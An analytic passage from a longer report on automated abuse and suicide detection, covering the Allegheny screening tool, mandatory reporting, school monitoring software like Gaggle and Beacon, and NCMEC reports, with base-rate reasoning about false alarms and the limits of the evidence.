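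Which children the disparity harms therefore depends on whether removal helps or hurts them. Black children bear more of the harm if foster care works as it seemed to in Illinois, but if it works as it seemed to in Michigan, where these allegations come from, white children at high risk may be missing out on protection. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, found that the national gap narrowed between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies removed fewer high-risk Black children. An agency could therefore narrow its gap without protecting any child better, and the researchers warn that the national change may have left more Black children exposed to abuse.

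Baron, Doyle and colleagues found in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* that investigators recorded a different race from the one families reported for 8–9% of Black and white children, which hid about a quarter of the racial disparity. They also found that earlier discrimination by hotline staff affects policies that use algorithms to equalize removals, because the algorithms only process cases that staff let through.

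### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates its risk scores from county records about the people named in a referral, including earlier child-protection cases, time in jail and use of public mental health services. Hotline staff and their supervisors see the score when deciding whether to investigate, but the investigator who visits the family does not, which keeps the score from influencing the later decision on removal.

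*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes how the county commissioned an ethical review before launch and an evaluation afterwards. The evaluation, which two Stanford researchers published in 2019, compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Staff became somewhat better at choosing cases that needed further action and slightly worse at choosing which ones to screen out. The agency's rates of opening cases for Black and white children moved closer together. The tool did not make decisions more consistent across staff. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the tool's effects from those of other changes in the agency, and "needed further action" largely meant that the agency later acted. The evaluation therefore shows that the tool changed decisions, but it doesn't show that children were safer.

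Critics nevertheless argue that the tool is biased against Black families, and there is good reason to worry. The tool is trained to predict removal, so if agencies remove Black children more readily at the same level of risk, an accurate prediction of removal will overstate the danger they face. Its inputs can also be skewed, because the county's records omit drug treatment that families pay for privately.

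In 2022, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere estimated that if the score alone had decided which families to investigate, the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%, compared with 9% when staff decided. The county then told them that their data had problems, including errors in the numbers that identified children. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022), they repeated the work with corrected data and reached the same main conclusion.

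The 2019 evaluation compared staff who had the tool with staff before it existed, while the later study compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone. Both can be right if the score helped staff make better decisions but relying on it alone would have led to worse ones. That reading fits Grimon and Mills' experiment in Colorado, in which access to a similar score narrowed racial gaps in investigations.

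Another test came from a software fault that, for a time, made the Allegheny system miscalculate some inputs and show staff wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, and some scores evidently didn't fit that information.

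That is encouraging for human review, though it depends on reviewers having information that the software lacks. Someone who reads only the message that triggered an alert may have no extra information on which to disagree. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny staff received minimal information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a game of learning what drove the scores. People who distrust a tool will sometimes ignore it when it is right, so overriding a score isn't proof of good judgment.

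### Laws that require everyone to report

A duty to report suspected abuse makes people pass on weaker suspicions, much as a lower alert threshold makes software flag weaker signals. Every American state requires some professionals to report, and about 18 states require every adult to. Professionals made over 70% of screened-in referrals in 2023, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*.

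*Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Grace Ho, Deborah Gross and Amie Bettencourt, 2017) used national records for 2013 to compare states where everyone had to report suspected abuse with the other states. Reports of physical abuse were less likely to be confirmed in the states where everyone had to report. The natural explanation is that the law brings in more calls from people who have seen little and are unsure what it means.

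A lower confirmation rate doesn't show that such a law fails to protect children. Suppose a state receives 1,000 reports and confirms 200. A new law adds 500 reports, of which investigators confirm 50. The confirmation rate drops from 20% to under 17%, but the state has found 50 more abused children. It has also investigated 450 more families without confirming anything. Whether the law does more good than harm depends on how an investigation affects those 450 families and what the agency does for the 50 children. Nationally, only a little over half of confirmed victims receive any services afterwards.

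The comparison is also weak because states with universal duties differ from other states in many ways. They define abuse differently and require different amounts of evidence, as the figures for Maine and New Jersey suggest. Data from a single year can't separate those differences from the effect of the law. A stronger study would follow states before and after they changed their laws. Baron and Gross cite one that did so for duties on particular occupations. It found that these duties increased the number of children investigated, but that increase doesn't show whether the children were better off.

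Texas and Arkansas recently moved in the other direction by banning anonymous reports. In the following year, referrals fell by 6% in Texas and 10% in Arkansas, according to Child Welfare Monitor. Supporters of the bans say that anonymous calls are often frivolous and put families through needless distress. Child Welfare Monitor points to research suggesting that some anonymous calls save children's lives. The drop in referrals can't settle this, because the totals don't separate malicious calls from those made by frightened neighbors. Other changes may also have contributed to the drop.

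Universal reporting duties could do harm in two ways. If an agency must look into many more weak reports with the same staff, investigators would have less time for the serious ones, and a law meant to reduce missed cases could increase them. The duties could also discourage disclosure, since a mother who needs help with a violent partner or a drug problem may avoid telling anyone who would have to report her. Ho and colleagues' comparison can't measure either effect.

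### Therapists' duty to warn

In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. The student stopped going to therapy, and about two months later he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person their patient threatens. Many other states then adopted a similar duty, while some allowed therapists to give a warning but didn't require it.

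An intervention did take place in this case, which is usually described as a failure to act. The intervention ended the student's contact with the person who knew most about his plans and did nothing to protect the victim. It may have made the killing more likely, though the student might well have killed her anyway.

States adopted these laws at different times and in different forms, so *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared changes in homicide rates in states that introduced a mandatory duty with changes elsewhere over the same period. This controls for constant differences between states, such as a long history of violence, and for national trends that affect all states equally. Mandatory duties were associated with about 5% more homicides, or 0.4 a year for every 100,000 people.

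That is a surprisingly large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that people who are in therapy, or would be without the law, commit one in ten homicides. The law would then have to increase their killings by half to raise total homicides by 5%. If they commit one in twenty, it would have to double their killings.

The comparison also assumes that homicide would otherwise have followed the same trend in states with and without the duty. Many states adopted the duty in the 1980s and early 1990s, when crack cocaine and gang violence were driving homicide up at different times in different places. A state whose courts or lawmakers were reacting to rising violence might have adopted it just as homicide was about to climb for other reasons. Edwards's finding is a reason to take the danger seriously, but weak evidence for the 5% figure.

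The law could nevertheless have increased homicides in several ways. Patients who know that a therapist may have to break confidentiality might hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy. Therapists, who can be sued for failing to warn, might turn away patients with a history of violence or avoid questions whose answers could create a legal duty. In each case, a dangerous person gets less treatment. Interviews with patients and therapists are better suited than state homicide rates to finding out which of these happened, and how often. But unlike a clinic's records, the rates include killings by people who never saw a therapist.

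## Records from school monitoring and suicide prediction

School monitoring software picks up suicidal or violent thoughts from searches, essays and chats that students mostly never meant an adult to read, whereas a therapist hears about them from a patient who has chosen to talk. Schools and software companies count the software's alerts, and most claims about whether monitoring helps students are based on those counts.

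### What the software scans and whom it alerts

Gaggle covers more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 American school districts, as Cai reports in *Beyond the Classroom* (2026). It scans their emails, documents, chats and images. GoGuardian Beacon scans searches, social media, email and web apps on school-issued devices. Since summer 2025 it has also covered conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to a GoGuardian press release (2025).

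Lightspeed Alert can catch words that a student has already deleted. A 16-year-old in Florida told Lurye that two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then erased it, and that someone came for them about five minutes later. Dunn's *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (2026) describes a court case about a school that punished a student for an email draft written off campus.

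Companies also rank what they find by urgency. Gaggle sends schools an alert about what it calls questionable content but phones them about a possible emergency. GoGuardian's Beacon has five categories. The most urgent, Active Planning, covers signs that a student is planning self-harm. A message such as "I want to die" with no sign of a plan counts as Suicide Ideation. The others are Self Harm, Help & Support and Suicide Research. Schools can switch off notifications for every category except Active Planning. An alert gives staff the student's name, the content and half an hour of browsing history, often with screenshots and a parent's contact details.

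Schools can also have GoGuardian staff check Active Planning alerts outside school hours. If a reviewer agrees with the software, the team phones people on a list the school drew up. GoGuardian reports that the team reaches this stage in less than three and a half minutes on average. The team does not phone parents, according to GoGuardian's *Escalation Lists*. The school employee who answers has to decide what to do next, and GoGuardian advises these employees to keep their phones close at all times.

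So the decision to send the police often falls to someone at home, perhaps in the middle of the night, who may have no other quick way to check on the student. Districts often ask local officers to make the visit, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. Linewize, which sells a rival product, suggests the police as a backup for districts that can't cover nights themselves.

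In Neosho, Missouri, police officers woke a 16-year-old girl and her family in the middle of the night because the Beacon software had flagged a poem she had written years before. She was in no danger, but the visit shook her. Her mother said a school counselor had felt she had no choice, because the counselor could not have forgiven herself for doing nothing if the girl had harmed herself. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* retells the case from a New York Times investigation. A Beacon alert shows when the software detected a text, which may be long after the student wrote it.

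School staff may also have little legal choice. The year Gaggle flagged the Tennessee girl's joke about killing Mexicans, the state passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". His criticism of the response is fair, but a company that sells alerts in a state with such a law should expect some alerts to lead to arrests.

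### Why most alerts can be false

An invented example shows how large the false-alarm problem can be when danger is rare. Suppose software monitors 100,000 students for a year, and 0.5% of them are in danger. It flags 80% of the students in danger (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of the others (its specificity).

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 |
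| No alert | 100 | 94,525 | 94,625 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 400 ÷ 5,375, or 7.4%, which means about twelve false alarms for every true alert. The software also misses 100 students in danger. Few people would accept twelve needless police visits at night to find one student in danger, though twelve needless chats with a counselor may be reasonable.

Even if the software found all 500 students in danger, the share of true alerts would rise only to 9.1%. To make half its alerts true without missing more of these students, it would have to avoid flagging 99.6% of the students who are not in danger.

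That is hard to achieve because the software scans so much text. If each student types 5,000 messages and searches a year, and the software wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless ones, about 5% of the students who are not in danger will set off a false alarm during the year. Even the 95% specificity in the example would therefore require very few mistakes per message or search.

The share of correct alerts also depends on what counts as danger. If danger means the kind of trouble a counselor would want to know about, and 3% of students have it, a third of the same software's alerts are correct.

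### Predicting suicide from health records

Companies rarely publish the false-alarm rates of school software, but researchers have published many tests of algorithms that predict suicide from health records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms identified 45% of those who later died by suicide and 46% of those who later needed hospital treatment for self-harm. Specificity was 95% for both outcomes, meaning the algorithms wrongly flagged about 5% of the patients who did not have the predicted outcome. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who did have the predicted outcome, was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm.

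Those figures come mostly from patients, who are at higher risk than other people. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so an algorithm of similar accuracy would be right about roughly one in a thousand of the people it flagged. The review also includes a study of American 13- to 17-year-olds who had visited mental health clinics. Its algorithm flagged only 26.5% of those who harmed themselves or died by suicide within 90 days, and 7.2% of the patients it flagged went on to do either.

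*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* measured the trade-off in lowering the threshold of a newer kind of model, using patients who had left hospital. The 5% with the highest scores included 45% of those who died by suicide within 180 days, and 1.6% of this group died by suicide in that period. The top 20% included 91% of the suicides, but only 0.8% of that group died by suicide.

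Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing who gets treatment, and are no better than older questionnaires. They recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm, whatever their score. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, so even these modest figures are uncertain.

In their review *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) pooled models from 42 studies of young people and found a more encouraging result, a sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts. But only five of the studies tested their models on data from a separate source, and models usually do worse in a new place. The invented example also assumes a sensitivity of 80%, and it still produces many false alarms.

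There is still some room for disagreement about whether such models are useful. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* points out that England's official guidance, which advises against using them after self-harm, relies on an evidence review of only two studies. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* notes that some models have performed reasonably well in narrow groups, such as veterans, though a precise score for all patients "remains elusive".

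School software might do better than these models because it picks up what a student is typing now. A search for a lethal dose is stronger evidence of immediate risk than a diagnosis from last year. But the software also has to sort through homework, song lyrics and jokes, which rarely appear in health records.

### What schools have recorded

Lurye reported an Associated Press analysis of Gaggle alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, which found that homework alone caused over 200 of the alerts that school officials judged to be nonissues. The district later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alarms. A little over a third of the alerts in the analysis were useful, well above the 7.4% in the invented example. But Gaggle also looks for violence and bullying, and the officials were judging whether an alert raised any real issue, so we can't tell from these records how often Gaggle is right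 about suicide.

The 72 involuntary hospitalizations that Lurye reported from Polk County, Florida, amount to about one for every seven Gaggle alerts. The district has over 100,000 students but averaged only about 125 alerts a year, perhaps because staff passed on only the most serious ones. If 0.5% of students were in danger in a given year, those alerts could have identified at most a quarter of them. The published totals don't include how the hospitalized students fared afterwards.

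False alarms also take up time that counselors could spend with students. Talmage Clubbs, who directs counseling services in Neosho, told the Times that alerts took up about a quarter of his time and about a third of other counselors', according to Reason. One administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts from students researching suicide for a class. The Pitch reported that the free version of Bark used in New Franklin, a Missouri district with about 400 students, has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022. That is at least several hundred alerts per student, far more than anyone could follow up.

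Monitoring can harm students even when it correctly identifies distress. In Durham, North Carolina, a Gaggle alert about self-harm led to a student being outed to their family, according to an advocate quoted in The Independent's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. The school board later stopped using Gaggle. In Vancouver, Washington, at least six students may have been outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender.

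The Vancouver records became public because the district accidentally gave reporters links to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, which anyone with a link could open without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that a school's emergency contacts, who often get alerts on their phones late at night, can respond quickly.

Surveys suggest that outing happens in more than a few districts, but they can't show how common it is. In 2024, 18% of LGBTQ+ students surveyed by the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology said that monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew. Many of them could have been describing the same case at a large school. Gaggle said in 2023 that it would stop flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as The Pitch noted.

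### Students found in time

Tracy Clements, then Neosho's director of counseling, doubted the software could help. Within weeks of trying an early version, she got an alert that a student had searched for how much of a medicine it takes to kill someone. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house and saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. She arranged help for the student and cried all the way home, she told The Pitch. She also said the software caught popular, successful students who hid their distress well, because "kids are more honest with Google".

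Nobody can know what that student would have done if Clements had not visited, but a suicide attempt seems likely enough that she was plainly right to go. This was also a gentler response than the one to the poem, because a school counselor came to the door.

In interviews for a 2023 RAND report, school staff gave similar accounts of students found in time. The report called monitoring one potentially useful way for schools to prevent suicide, according to K-12 Dive, while parents, advocates and some staff worried about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy. Paige and two of the other researchers were more critical later, writing in TIME that monitoring might well create more problems than it solves. The interviews can support both views because they show that the software sometimes finds a student in danger, but not how often it does so or how many other students it harms.

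According to EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025), companies also publish totals, based on internal data, of the students they say they have saved. In its *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), Gaggle says it helped save 1,088 student lives in the 2024–25 school year. That is hard to believe as a count of prevented suicides. At the general population's suicide rate of one in 10,000 a year, about 580 of Gaggle's 5.8 million students would die. Gaggle's total would mean that at least 1,088 would have died without its software, nearly twice as many.

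GoGuardian said that Beacon had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to a footnote in the press release, this number is the count of students whom Beacon's alerts had identified as at risk. The claim is therefore correct only if all of these students would otherwise have come to harm and every response worked.

Neosho's own record is more impressive. The district lost an average of two students a year to suicide before it adopted Beacon in 2020, and none in the next four years. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of four years without a death would be about 1 in 3,000. Something probably changed, but it may not have been the software. Clements had already started a communitywide mental health task force, and she doesn't give Beacon full credit. Suicides among young people can also cluster, so a district that seeks help after a run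 of deaths may see fewer afterwards anyway.

### The GoGuardian Beacon study

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, is much better evidence than these totals because it counts deaths and has a comparison group. It covers 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 others from 2018 to 2022. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

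GoGuardian seems to have taken part in the research. In its announcement of the results, GoGuardian (2025) wrote "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data", next to an invitation to request a product demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in a favorable result, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

The design compares changes over time, like Edwards's study of therapists' duty to warn, and has the same weakness. It can't rule out the effects of other changes in the Beacon counties around the same time. Districts that bought the software and kept it may also have hired counselors or, like Neosho, built a wider prevention program. According to the paper, the study allows only limited conclusions about cause.

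School closures could also have distorted the comparison. Sabia and Schaller found that youth suicide historically fell during summers and rose again earlier in counties where school started in August. This pattern broke down when the pandemic began. If the Beacon counties kept lessons online for longer, that may have reduced suicides there. Counties that stayed online longer might also have been more likely to buy software for school laptops. Adjusting for region and demographics would remove only part of this distortion.

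The size of the difference is another reason for caution. Suppose every young person in a county attended a school with Beacon, and the software flagged 80% of those who would otherwise die by suicide. To cut the suicide rate by 26.4%, schools would have to save a third of the flagged students who would otherwise die. If only half of the county's young people attended schools with Beacon, those schools would have to save two-thirds. If the software also flagged only 45% of those who would otherwise die, as the health-record algorithms did, saving all of them would not be enough. By comparison, the offers of help in Simon and colleagues' trial did not measurably reduce self-harm.

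Any real benefit is therefore probably smaller than 26%, though even a much smaller one would save many lives if it held nationwide. The result also makes it less likely that Beacon caused a large rise in youth suicide. No newer evaluation with a comparison group appears to have come out by December 2026.

### Why alert counts can't settle the question

Suppose that 40 of the 5,375 students with alerts in the invented example would attempt suicide if the school did not respond. If the school's response has no effect, 99.3% of the flagged students will make no attempt. That share rises to 99.6% if the response halves the number of attempts and falls to 98.5% if it doubles them. In all three cases, staff would see almost every student make no attempt after a frightening alert, and could easily conclude that the response had worked.

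Better records would help only a little. GoGuardian asks staff to mark whether its Beacon software put each alert in the right category. Those marks could show how often staff agree with the software, but staff can't mark the cases it missed, and their agreement doesn't show whether the response helped. RAND advised schools to track what happens to students after an alert, according to K-12 Dive, but schools would still have no comparison with similar students whom nobody contacted.

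Companies could make such a comparison without ignoring emergencies. Schools can already choose not to receive alerts in Beacon's milder categories. In schools that agreed, GoGuardian could randomly choose which alerts about students researching suicide to send and log the rest without sending them, as the software did in the first kidney trial.

Active Planning alerts are too serious to withhold at random, but GoGuardian's reviewers already decide which of them justify a call. If some reviewers are stricter than others, and alerts are assigned to them at random, researchers could compare the reviewers' cases as Emanuel and colleagues compared doctors. The researchers would also need hospital and death records, because a school may never learn of a suicide attempt by a former student, or by a current student at home.

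## Records from platforms that report child abuse material

A school can decide whom its monitoring software alerts, but US law requires an online platform that finds apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The center's reporting system, the CyberTipline, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Companies sent more than 99% of them.

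### From a match to a police file

Most detection relies on hashes, the digital fingerprints of images already identified. Many systems use hashes that change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so altered copies still match. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. The list held over 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025.

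The classifiers that some companies use to find new images make more mistakes, because the right classification depends on what a picture means. But new images can matter most, since the child in them may still be within the abuser's reach.

Only some companies have an employee look at the flagged file before sending the report. NCMEC then tries to work out where the user is and makes the report available to the police there. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States. In Germany, staff at the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) first check whether the content breaks German law, then look for leads and pass the case to the local police.

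The platform usually closes the user's account at about the same time, without waiting for the police to investigate. It doesn't have to reopen the account if they find no crime.

### Why platforms report when in doubt

American companies don't have to search for abuse material, but they must report it once they know of it. Since 2024, a large platform that knowingly fails to report can face a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offense. The law also protects companies from most lawsuits over the reports they make. A needless report therefore does the company little harm, and most of the burden falls on the user and the police.

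The same 2024 law, the REPORT Act, added a duty to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025, and reports of trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes part of the growth to the new duty, so these figures can't show how much the crimes increased.

The rules on search warrants make human review more valuable. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company employee has already opened a file, the police can generally open it without a warrant, because they learn nothing the company didn't know. Courts disagree about files that only software has examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open four email attachments that Google's software had matched to known images, because no Google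 employee had looked at them. Other appeals courts have allowed such searches.

In an earlier case, *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), another appeals court treated NCMEC itself as part of the government. NCMEC's staff therefore can't safely open files that nobody at the company has viewed, which makes it harder to tell urgent reports from trivial ones.

An employee who looks at the file can thus stop a mistaken report and speed up a correct one. But Congress can't easily order companies to search, because a company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent, and courts could then throw out the evidence.

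### What police can use

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police to act on, and "informational" if it doesn't or if the image is viral and many people have already reported it. It counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to more than the total, perhaps because some reports count twice. A referral isn't necessarily evidence of a crime, so police records are a better guide to how many reports are useful.

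| | Reports from NCMEC | What the police concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 52% criminally relevant |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 20% confirmed as abuse material, 10% actionable |
| Switzerland | Not given | About 20% criminally relevant |

The German figures come from BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), an official press release. The share was similar in 2023, when 89,336 of 180,287 reports were relevant, according to Bundestag (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained the Irish figures from the police and published them in 2022. The Swiss figure is the weakest of the three. Opponents of scanning often quote the Swiss federal police as saying that about 80% of the reports are not criminally relevant, but they usually omit the underlying counts.

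A report can be "not criminally relevant" without being false. A picture may be reportable in the United States but legal in Germany, or the police may be unable to tell whether the person in it is 17 or 19. German law also partly exempts teenagers who exchange pictures of themselves by consent. Critics often treat "not criminally relevant" as "false", and *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) calls half of Germany's reports false in a heading. Some reports are mistakes. In Ireland, 471 reports (11%) contained no abuse material, and some of those showed children playing on a beach. For more than two-thirds of the Irish reports, the police neither confirmed abuse material nor put the report in that group.

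A report may describe a crime even when the person reported is no danger to children. Heise online's *Sexual abuse* cites BKA figures showing that 40% of German suspects in child and youth pornography cases are themselves children or adolescents. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that some share pictures of themselves out of curiosity or peer pressure. For several years, German law treated even forwarding such a picture to a teacher as a warning as a serious crime. Lawmakers reduced the penalty in 2024, but possession in these cases is still an offense.

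Facebook similarly examined 150 accounts that it had reported to NCMEC in 2020 and 2021, and estimated that more than 75% of the users had no malicious intent. Many had shared an image out of outrage or as a tasteless joke. In these cases the software identified the image correctly, and the child in it is harmed again each time someone shares it. But as a warning that the user will abuse a child, the report is probably a false alarm, and a more accurate image detector would not prevent it.

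Even relevant reports often don't lead to a separate case. Münch said that the BKA forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times in 2024, equal to 15% of the number of relevant reports. He also said that 75% of leads result in an identified suspect. Both figures can be true if one case often combines many reports, so the other 85% of reports were not necessarily useless.

The eastern state of Thuringia opened 602 investigations from NCMEC reports in 2021, according to Thüringer Landtag's *Anzahl der in Thüringen verarbeiteten Hinweise* (2022). If reports were spread evenly by population, about 2,000 of Germany's 78,601 reports that year concerned Thuringia, so perhaps three in ten led to an investigation. Nobody seems to have published how many reports end in a conviction. In September 2026, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues asked how many of the relevant reports from 2024 had led to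 investigations, searches and charges or convictions, in a parliamentary question from the AfD party titled *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (2026). No answer appears to be public yet.

### When reports delay the search for a child

A useless report can harm a child it doesn't concern. In an invented example, a police unit receives 2,000 reports a year, 40 of which would lead to a child who is being abused now. It has time to investigate 1,000 and can't tell which reports are useful, so on average it finds 20 children. Then platforms lower their reporting thresholds and send another 2,000 reports, four of which would lead to a child. The unit still investigates 1,000 reports, but now only 44 in 4,000 would lead to a child, so on average it finds 11.

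The police rescue fewer abused children even though the platforms have detected more of them. This happens whenever a police unit has a fixed staff, has no way to sort reports, and receives extra reports that are less likely than the existing ones to lead it to a child. If the unit could recognize the most urgent reports, the extra ones would do much less damage.

In practice, the reports are hard to sort. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people at platforms, at NCMEC, in law enforcement and elsewhere for a study published in April 2024. Officers told them that two reports can look the same even though investigating one would uncover ongoing abuse and the other would lead nowhere. Many reports lacked basic information about the user or the offense. Platforms could tick a box to mark a file as a likely meme, but often didn't. By the estimates the researchers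 collected, between 5% and 8% of American reports led to an arrest.

The study doesn't estimate how many children the police reached too late. The German police describe the same problem. They received 55,635 reports from NCMEC in 2020 and 205,728 in 2024, and heise online describes BKA officers as already overwhelmed.

NCMEC does some sorting before reports reach the police. In 2025 it escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. It also uses hashes to set aside repeats, which make up about half of the images and nearly three-quarters of the videos that companies send. Images of one child have turned up 1.4 million times in 20 years.

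### The surge in AI-related reports

The Stanford researchers warned that realistic AI-generated images would soon add to the already large volume of reports. NCMEC recorded 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding possible abuse material in data for training AI models, so most of the increase has little to do with people making such images. None of Amazon's reports contained information that could lead the police to an offender or a victim.

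EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a much lower total, more than 400,000, from the research institute Childlight. The difference is probably Amazon's reports, since subtracting them from the larger total leaves a number close to Childlight's. Many of the 400,000 reports don't establish how AI was involved. NCMEC counts over 182,000 reports in which someone possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material, about 12% of the total that includes Amazon's reports.

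Amazon was right to remove child abuse images from its training data, and US law gave it good reason to report them. But a million reports about files with no known owner help the police only if they are sent in a form that lets the police easily set them aside.

More than 10% of industry reports in 2025 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offense took place. NCMEC names 12 companies that had this problem in more than half their reports. They include Amazon AI Services, the chatbot companies Character Technologies and X.AI, and Lightspeed Systems, which makes the school monitoring software Lightspeed Alert. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon and X.AI improved considerably in early 2026.

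### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. A nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video appointment. The father took them on his phone, the doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in 2022, identifying the father only as Mark.

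The phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Two days after taking them, Mark lost his Google account, and with it his email, his contacts, years of family photos and his phone number. He explained the infection in an appeal, which Google rejected.

Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. They had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought must have been a private family moment with his wife. Human review failed to prevent the mistake because the reviewers could see the pictures but not the conversation with the nurse. By contrast, the Allegheny hotline staff who caught faulty risk scores could look up the family's history.

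The police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He couldn't tell Mark by phone or email, because Google had shut off both, so Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google never restored the account.

Without the flag, Mark would almost certainly have kept his account, and no officer would have read his messages. A harsher investigator might also have put his custody of his son at risk. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who also lost his account permanently even though the police cleared him after a similar report. Two cases can't show how common such mistakes are. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, but it hasn't said how many of those users the police later cleared.

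### Suicide after an investigation

A suspect can lose their family, job and home within days of a police search for abuse images, before any court has considered the evidence. A systematic review by Key and colleagues (2021) found limited evidence of a raised risk of suicidal behavior among people accused or convicted of child sexual abuse or image offenses.

One source is a collection of about a hundred suicides by suspects, which the FBI researchers Hoffer and Shelton published in 2013. It can help the police plan a search by showing when and how suspects kill themselves. Because it includes only suspects who died, it can't be used to work out what share of all suspects die this way.

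Operation Ore, a British investigation that began in 2002, allows a rough estimate of the suicide risk among suspects. The police had a list of more than 7,000 people whose card details appeared in the records of an American company that sold access to websites, some of which contained abuse images. They searched about 4,300 homes, and an estimated 33 suspects killed themselves. At the usual rate for British men, about 18 per 100,000 a year, a group of 4,300 would have fewer than one suicide a year.

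A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of these men may already have been at high risk, since living with such a secret could make someone suicidal, but the investigation very likely played some part. The estimate also can't separate suspects who were searched from those who only feared a search.

It also does not separate the guilty from the wrongly accused. Some people were on the list because criminals had used their stolen card details. One suspect, a commodore who commanded British forces in Gibraltar, was found dead in his swimming pool in January 2005, soon after the navy relieved him of his post. Examiners had found no abuse images on his computer equipment, and the coroner could not determine whether the death was suicide or an accident. When a suspect dies before trial, guilt usually remains unresolved, so we may never know how many innocent people have died this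 way. No study appears to give a suicide rate for people wrongly accused because of an automated report.

If a guilty suspect dies by suicide, that is still a harm caused by intervening, but not intervening could leave a child with an abuser. It is more useful to compare searches with and without precautions, such as asking the suspect about suicidal thoughts and arranging for someone to stay with them. These precautions take little effort and would also protect innocent suspects.

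Failing to act can also end in suicide. In financial sextortion, an offender tricks a victim, often a teenage boy, into sending a nude picture and then demands money. NCMEC received an average of 137 financial sextortion reports a day in 2025 and knows of at least three dozen American boys who took their own lives after it happened to them.

### Children found through reports

Platform reports have led the police to many offenders whom nobody else had reported. Britain's National Crime Agency has said that police there arrest around 800 people and safeguard about 1,200 children a month in cases of online child abuse, and that industry reports supply many of the leads. "Safeguard" can cover a child who only lives with a suspect, but even if only one in ten of these children was being abused, there would be more than 1,400 abused children a year.

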